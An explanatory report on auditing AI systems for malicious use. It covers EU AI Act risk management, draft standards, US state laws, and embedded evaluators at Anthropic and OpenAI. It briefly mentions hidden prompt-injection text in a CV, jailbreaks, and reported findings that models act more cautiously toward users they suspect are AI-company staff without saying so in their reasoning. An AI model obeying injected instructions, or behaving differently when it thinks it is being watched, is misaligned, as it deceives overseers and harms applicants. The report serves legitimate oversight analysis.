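Suppose the retouching company installs the better filter, and 10 of 20,000 attempts succeed in automated tests. The company can expect about 10 harmful images a month, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 18. If 70% of the men would otherwise have used another app, the feature adds about three of the 10. Someone then has to decide whether to keep offering the feature.

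A named senior manager who has the authority to withdraw the feature, and who will answer for the result, should decide whether to accept the risk. The auditor should not decide, because at the next audit they would be checking their own judgement. The developers who built the feature are also a poor choice, since they have an interest in keeping it. The manager should sign a short record of the estimate, its range, the reasons for accepting the risk and the date the acceptance expires.

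Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military safety standard that Khlaaf recommends as a model for AI, the more serious a risk is, the more senior the official who must accept it. At the retouching company, a product manager could accept the risk of blurred hair, but only the chief executive should be able to accept the 10 images. Even the chief executive cannot accept a risk that the law forbids. If the filter falls below the standard in the ban on intimate images, the company has to improve the filter or remove the function.

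The military standard also requires a representative of the system's users to agree before anyone accepts a serious risk. For malicious use, that would mean consulting the wrong people, since the users include the man who digitally undresses his colleague in a picture, while the colleague bears the risk and has no say. The company could ask an organisation that supports victims of image abuse to comment before the chief executive signs, and attach its comments to the record.

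## What the law requires of these audits

None of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States requires an independent audit of the portrait-retouching service. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images applies to it, but the company judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. Lawmakers have mostly reserved formal assessments for systems with sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies often carry out these assessments themselves.

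Suppose the retouching company also starts selling recruitment agencies a program that ranks job applications. The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company has duties for this program that it doesn't have for its retouching service. The program can also go wrong in two different ways. An applicant might hide the words "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV. Or a recruiter who doesn't want to hire anyone over 50 might give the program the CVs of 20 young employees as examples of good staff, so that it rejects older applicants.

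### When the high-risk rules start

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the ranking program, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing companies.

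Until those dates, an auditor can still use the high-risk rules as criteria, but only because the company or its customers have chosen them.

### Article 9 and foreseeable misuse

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider has to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
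2. estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate other risks that show up in data collected after the system goes on sale;
4. adopt measures to address the risks identified in step 1.

This list has a gap because step 4 refers back only to step 1, which covers the intended purpose, and not to step 2, which includes misuse. On a very literal reading, the company would have to evaluate the risk of the recruiter's age discrimination but could then ignore it.

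That reading is probably wrong. Recital 65 describes measures against risks from both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and it would be odd to require an evaluation that had no consequences. Article 9 also requires the provider to judge the system's overall residual risk acceptable, which it can hardly do while leaving out a risk it has just evaluated. An auditor should therefore expect to see measures against misuse, though a company disputing a finding that they are missing could cite some of the text in its defense.

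The measures have an order of preference. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and inform and, where appropriate, train the system's users. In the recruiter example, the company could stop the program from learning from examples that reveal age. If it keeps that feature, it could alert the agency when shortlisted candidates are much younger than the applicants overall. Telling recruiters in the manual not to discriminate would be a poor substitute for either measure.

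Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. It requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but it ties these to the system's intended purpose and does not mention adversarial testing. A provider could therefore try to evaluate misuse through written analysis alone.

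An audit of the ranking program that only reviewed documents would be hard to defend, because testing the program takes so little work. Testers could write 200 equally strong applications, half of them from people over 50, and give the program the recruiter's 20 examples. If nobody over 50 reached the top 20, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, since it would produce that result only about once in three million attempts.

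### Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its cybersecurity provision requires them to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. This covers the applicant with the white text but not the recruiter, who is authorised to use the system and exploits no vulnerability.

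The 2026 amendments added another way to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Under the new Article 42(3), reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a high-risk system counts as complying if it falls within the scope of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software products. Its Article 12(1) has three conditions:

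- the product meets the Act's essential security requirements, such as protection against unauthorised access;
- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the Act's requirements;
- the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The third condition means that a manufacturer can't ignore Article 15. A declaration that covered ordinary break-ins but omitted hidden instructions in CVs could be challenged. Article 12(1) already gave such products this benefit, so the new paragraph mainly adds the same rule to the AI Act.

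The shortcut may not help the ranking program. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products and the remote processing they depend on, but generally not stand-alone online services. If recruiters use the program only through a browser, the company will probably have to meet Article 15 directly. Standards for the shortcut are also at an early stage. The first one supporting the Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

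### Whether misuse is left to Article 9 alone

Article 42(3) now lets a company satisfy Article 15 with evidence that concerns only break-ins and vulnerabilities. This amendment does not weaken the law on malicious use, because Article 15 never covered the recruiter, who still falls under Article 9.

Other articles also address misuse, but for most harm done through a high-risk system that works as designed, only Article 9 makes the provider evaluate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Article 13 requires the instructions to mention foreseeable misuse that may create risks. Article 14 requires human oversight designed to prevent or reduce risks, including those from misuse, but in this case the overseer may be the recruiter himself. The ban on intimate images deals with misuse directly, but only for that material.

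It is unclear whether Article 15 covers jailbreaking. A recruiter who rewords his request until the program ranks people by age alters the system's behaviour by exploiting a weakness. But he is a customer with permission to use the system, so he may not be an "unauthorised third party". Arguably, the company authorised him only to rank applications, not to defeat its filter, which would bring him under Article 15. Until a court decides, auditors should test jailbreaks under both articles, since the same experiment can serve for both.

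A company might show customers a declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act as proof that its program is "secure". Even if the declaration is accurate, the auditor still needs the Article 9 file and should check whether it covers the recruiter.

### What the draft standards add

The articles are short, and companies will mostly work from technical standards. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write these at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

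CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) copies the AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse and adds a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". Like the similar wording in ISO 14971, this note supports the broad reading of the definition but does not settle whether that reading is correct. Another note covers the behaviour of all types of relevant users. The draft has a separate clause on identifying misuse and applies the provider's criteria for acceptable risk to both misuse and the intended purpose.

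The draft does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. Providers must set their own objective criteria, so two companies could follow the standard and tolerate very different amounts of age discrimination. An auditor would have to examine both how each company chose its criteria and whether it met them.

It also covers only health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can affect these. A bank's financial loss from a forged identity photograph would not count by itself, but the harm to the person whose name the forger used probably would.

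The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and attempts to extract confidential information. The white text on the CV fits its definition of "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker places instructions in data that the system later processes. The draft also defines direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the system, which suggests that it counts at least some jailbreaks by customers as attacks.

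Under prEN 18282, foreseeable misuse is a factor in setting the right level of resilience against outsiders, a much smaller role than it has in the risk management draft. For example, a company might consider that recruiters share passwords, which makes it easier for an outsider to get in. But a recruiter who logs in with his own password and uses the system to discriminate does not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, the properties that prEN 18282 protects.

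The two drafts also differ on testing. The cybersecurity draft has headings for adversarial testing, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. The risk management draft has a chapter on testing, with headings for a test plan, real-world trials and reporting, but none for adversarial testing. If the final versions keep this difference, companies will have clearer instructions for tests that imitate the applicant than for tests that imitate the recruiter.

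Both drafts date from May 2026, and Danish Standards gave 30 July as the end of the public consultation on each. Germany's consultation on the risk management draft ran later, from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN and CENELEC can publish a standard without a final formal vote if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they then keep the comments for the next version. This saves time, but criticism of how the drafts treat misuse might then not affect the first edition.

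The reference for EN 18286, the standard on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A company can therefore already get a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not yet for its handling of misuse.

The retouching company can use prEN 18228 for its original service because, as Danish Standards points out, companies can use the AI standards whatever their level of legal risk. The criteria of a voluntary audit would then cover the forger, although no law requires this.

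### When a provider may assess itself

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, Article 43 requires its provider to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes Articles 9 to 15 as the core of this assessment.

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, and nobody outside the company needs to test the system. The provider checks its quality management, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the way it designed and monitors the system matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

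Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, have stricter rules. Providers can assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or official common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to carry out assessments. If the standards are still unfinished in December 2027 and there are no common specifications, all providers will have to use a notified body.

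For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the law on that product. Some of these laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. But adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire a notified body.

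The case for self-assessment is that the provider knows its system best and that Europe may not have enough qualified assessors for every recruitment program. The drawback is that providers have the most reason to be lenient when they assess misuse. The company earns money from the feature that learns from examples, and the person judging whether recruiters will abuse it may report to the person who sells it.

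Self-assessment is harder still when the provider rents its AI model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff at an Italian bank, wrote guiding questions to help providers of recruitment systems collect evidence for Articles 9 to 15. They found that the provider remains responsible for compliance but may depend on the model's developer for technical information. They did not test the questions empirically, so it is not yet clear how much the questions help.

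Article 25 of the AI Act partly addresses this dependence. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The retouching company should ask for such an agreement before it builds the ranking program, while it can still choose another supplier.

If a high-risk system does not comply, authorities can order the provider to fix it or take it off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies, the lower of the two amounts is the limit, as under the ban on intimate images, so the retouching company could be fined at most €60,000.

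### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm across the EU from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

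Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including conducting and documenting adversarial testing. It is more explicit about red teaming than Article 9. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and other attacks. They have had these duties since August 2025.

Malicious use is in scope because the systemic risks include those that come from a model's use, and recital 110 mentions intentional misuse. But the harm has to be on a large scale. The risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon would easily qualify, while one man using the same model to make a fake nude of a colleague would not.

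Developers can show compliance by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security tells them to examine four systemic risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control over the model.

The Code lists red teaming and trials that measure how much a model helps people among the ways to evaluate a model. It calls for developers to be as skilled at getting the most out of the model as realistic misusers would be. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when the developer has looked for a qualified one and found none.

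Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The assurance role is the closest to an internal audit. Developers must give people in these roles adequate money, staff, information and computing power. An auditor can check this fairly easily, for example by asking how much computing time the assurance team requested last year and how much it received.

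The European Commission enforces Article 55 and can demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Three American state laws

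California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could lock in poor practices, but waiting to regulate could expose people to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own methods, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. The report also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

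This approach makes sense for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. But a company that writes its own criteria has a reason to keep them vague, since California can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its framework. A promise to "test for misuse before each major release" is safer for the company than a promise to "release no model that gives forbidden help in more than 1% of 5,000 attempts", but it is much less useful to an auditor.

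SB 53 covers some malicious use, but a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon and cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. On a literal reading, a criminal who directed the model at every step might fall outside the cyberattack part of the definition, although a red team would want to test for this sort of misuse.

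New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because the law follows California's model, the auditors will probably spend much of their time checking whether a developer followed its own framework. If so, a developer whose framework promised little about misuse could pass, although the audit would still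 catch one that promised careful testing and didn't do it.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It contained four commitments without dates, and in December the companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

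The auditor could arrive a month before the standards exist, which is a little awkward. Auditors could use that time to argue for criteria that include malicious use, but companies could also hire them for a narrower job and write the standards afterwards. Each company has its own internal standards, so six companies could all receive clean reports after being tested on different things.

The accord is a real change because its deadline for hiring outside auditors falls more than a year before Illinois requires any audits. But Stan notes that no deadline applies to finishing the audits. A company that hired an auditor on 31 December and never received a report would have met the accord's deadline.

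### The requirements compared

| Rules | Who is assessed | By whom | Against what | Is misuse in scope? | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: most stand-alone high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 | Provider | The provider itself | Articles 9–15 | Yes, mainly under Article 9 | The provider must fix the system before selling it; authorities can fine it |
| AI Act: biometric systems, from 2 December 2027 | Provider | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the standards | Articles 9–15 | Yes, mainly under Article 9 | A notified body can refuse a certificate |
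| AI Act: regulated products, from 2 August 2028 | Provider | Depends on the product law | Articles 9–15 and the product law | Yes, mainly under Article 9 | The product cannot lawfully go on sale |
| AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer | The developer, with outside evaluators in many cases under the Code | Article 55, usually through the Code | Yes, if the harm is large-scale | The Commission can order changes or impose fines |
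| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No independent audit required | Their own published frameworks | Yes, if catastrophic | Fines for breaking the framework |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | No annual independent audit required | Their own published frameworks | Probably, if catastrophic | Fines for violations |
| Illinois, SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | An independent auditor, every year | Probably their own frameworks, in large part | Probably, if catastrophic | Evidence the state could use for enforcement |
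| White House accord | Six companies | An external auditor | Probably each company's internal standards | Depends on those standards | No legal penalty |

A notified body can stop a sale by refusing a certificate. When a provider assesses itself, an authority can step in only after it learns of a problem. The retouching company would keep its assessment of the ranking program on file and hand it over on request, so a regulator might not read what the company wrote about dishonest recruiters until an applicant had complained.

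## Auditors' access, independence and degree of assurance

A clean audit report provides little assurance if the auditor saw only what the company chose to show or feared losing the company as a client. When AI developers do give outsiders non-public information, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time, and the public rarely sees the terms, according to Brundage and colleagues. Readers therefore need to know what the auditor could see, who paid for the work and who could remove text from the report.

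### What each kind of access can show

At the portrait-retouching service, an auditor could have any of six kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can learn about misuse | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | How often a customer succeeds with the safeguards on | Very little, since any customer has the same access |
| Image model without its filters | What a misuser could get if the filters failed | A stolen password would open an unfiltered service |
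| Model internals and training data | Whether the model has abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal | A thief could copy the model and run it anywhere |
| Logs of real abuse | How often customers attempt misuse, and how | A leak would expose victims' pictures and methods that work |
| Internal documents | What managers knew, and when | A leak would reveal trade secrets and unrepaired weaknesses |
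| Staff | What nobody wrote down | Employees may disclose secrets, or suffer for speaking openly |

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor needs little more than customer accounts and enough attempts to check that ordinary customers can't obtain nude pictures, but needs the model without its filters to check that it can't produce them at all. Neither kind of access can support a claim that misuse is rare, because the amount of misuse also depends on how many people try, and the best evidence of that is in the company's logs.

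The audited company supplies its own logs, so the auditor should check that they are complete. One way is to have testers attempt misuse from ordinary-looking accounts, write down the times, and later look for those attempts in the log. If testers made 40 attempts and someone had deleted 10% of the entries at random, the chance that all 40 would still be there is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. This works only if the company can't tell the testers from other customers.

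Ordinary-looking accounts also matter in audits of chatbots. In August 2026, the nonprofit AI laboratory Transluce reported that advanced models behave differently depending on who they think the user is. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* An auditor using only a developer-issued account might therefore see better behaviour than a criminal would. Access to the models' written reasoning helps less than it used to, because newer models no longer mention there that they recognise the user, as older ones sometimes did.

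Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. It also matters who chooses the people. Suppose a company has 50 engineers, and five of them know that managers cancelled an embarrassing test. An auditor who interviews 15 engineers at random has about an 85% chance of meeting at least one of the five, but the chance could be zero if the managers choose the 15.

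Auditors can also become targets for thieves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, described two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but the March theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to a model without safeguards.

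Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk, such as letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The retouching company could similarly let an auditor read its abuse log in the office, with the faces blurred, and take away only the counts.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the applicable rules and industry best practice. They want this done for each of their four categories of risk: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects.

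The categories overlap. If a thief copies the retouching company's image model, that is a failure of information security, but much of the harm comes later, when he removes the filters and sells fake nudes. An auditor who tested for misuse only on the company's website would miss that harm.

Brundage and colleagues call such a mistake an "abstraction error", meaning judging the whole by examining only one part. They argue that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, and that a model can do harm even if no customer uses it. For example, a technician at the retouching company could run an unreleased model without filters and make pictures of his colleagues. Testing the website would not reveal this, but an audit of who can run the model might.

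*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar case. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before release, which is too late to catch problems that arise during development. Many risks also depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote the paper.

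Company-level assessment is feasible, at least in a limited form. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes, so the exercise provides little evidence about customers who misuse a product.

### Four levels of assurance

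Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence to place in an audit of a frontier AI developer. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Who should reach it |
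|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A good deal of information from the company; the conclusions mainly concern one system | Frontier developers generally, as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information and looks more broadly at the company | The developers closest to the state of the art, in the near term |
| AAL-3 | Less again, across the company's relevant systems and processes | Nobody yet, though leading developers should run pilots |
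| AAL-4 | So little that the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Nobody yet; pilots would come after AAL-3 |

A high AAL doesn't mean that the system is safe. An AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that a developer's safeguards are bad.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that current practice reached AAL-1 at best and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They want funders to pay for research that would make those two levels possible and affordable.

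Even a small company could deceive its auditor. A dishonest retouching company, for example, could apply a strict filter to accounts it suspects of belonging to the auditor and a lax one to everyone else. It could also show the auditor one image model and use another for half its customers. Planted records and unannounced tests would catch some of these tricks. To rule them all out, the auditor would need a trustworthy account of everything the company's computers had done. That would be harder to get at a frontier developer, which has far more computers and good reason to keep its unreleased models secret.

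Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to examine the recommended levels critically, but a weak objection to the scale itself, which readers can use to recognise a weak audit.

### Internal auditors, paid firms and governments

A company's own auditors usually have the most access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and gives it independent assurance about how the company manages its risks. Internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. They may be employees, an outside firm, or outside specialists working under an internal head of audit.

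Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. System-level audits cover the controls around the model, such as access rights and monitoring, and governance-level audits cover who makes decisions and who can stop a release. Assurance about a model goes out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, and it costs the most to renew. Assurance about governance lasts longest and costs the least.

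Internal auditing is cheap and durable, but it provides the least direct evidence about misuse. An internal auditor might confirm that only the retouching company's chief executive can approve a new editing feature, and still not know whether a forger can use it. The auditor also works for the company whose practices they criticise, and customers may never read the report. Reporting to the board helps when the board is independent of the managers, but it helps much less at a small company, where the chief executive may own most of the shares.

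A paid outside firm is more independent of management than an internal team, but it usually has less access and may want more work from the same client.

Government testers don't need the company's money, but they face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. This could give a developer's friends or enemies in the White House a way to influence the people testing its models, though it doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence.

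Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. In principle, they can see almost as much as internal auditors and still publish their findings, but this depends on their contracts.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six staff have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but has no veto over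 their conclusions. Amodei had said that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

The first results, published on 5 November, came from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

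*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

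On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it disagreed with Anthropic. METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and other non-public data. Its published disagreement is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's lack of a veto holds in practice, but outsiders can't check who was right because they can't see much of the evidence.

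### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and names four assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays before they publish. The rest of the terms differ:

| Assessor | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
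| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
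| Goodfire | Problems that show up inside a model during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its contract in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and say whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

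According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also means that Apollo can use an employee's warning as a lead but not as evidence by itself. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

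Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

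Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as voluntary but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. OpenAI could still meet the promise later, and it and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

The four OpenAI assessments and METR's first assessment at Anthropic are mostly about whether models might act against their developers, rather than whether customers might misuse a working product. A developer therefore can't cite these pilots as evidence that outsiders have checked its defences against fraud or fake nudes. A similar arrangement could work well for misuse, though, because embedded assessors could read abuse logs that a company would never send outside.

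### Who decides what the public sees

Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

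According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the labs sought this control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic answered that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. This partly confirms the story, at least for new firms. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose large cuts.

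The companies want control for two main reasons. They fear that evaluators could carry commercial secrets to a rival, and the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Some information would also help people do harm. Anthropic gives both reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work.

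Publishing an audit's findings can help misusers, but often only a small part of them poses that danger. If testers find a wording that makes the retouching service produce nudes, publishing it would give every customer the method. The auditor can still publish how often the wording worked and how much time and money the testers spent. Trade secrets are harder to separate from findings, because the details that would help a competitor may be the same ones that show how dangerous a model is. Krywko reports that Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

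In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more fundamentally to private evidence because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control. She argues that it is therefore premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" as if such methods existed. She also thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that auditors exist because some details should stay confidential and need experts to interpret them.

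Cotra's objection is strongest where the auditor's conclusion is mostly a judgement. It is weaker where the auditor reports a count, such as how many times testers got a nude picture, because another team could repeat the test. A company that redacts a report should therefore have to leave in the conclusions and error ranges, and the auditor should mark each cut and explain how it affects what readers can check.

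### Payment, jobs and future access

The usual objection to paid auditors is that they won't criticise the company that pays them. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, according to Stan. According to the headline of an earlier article in The Next Web, Anthropic was paying the firm and had said that this was not how it should work.

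Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because an evaluator's reputation, donations and future research may still depend on getting access again. An auditor's future fees may depend on it too. Suppose the retouching company pays €10,000 for an annual audit, and the auditor hopes to keep the client for another five years. A harsh report wouldn't cost the auditor this year's fee, but it could put €50,000 of later income at risk.

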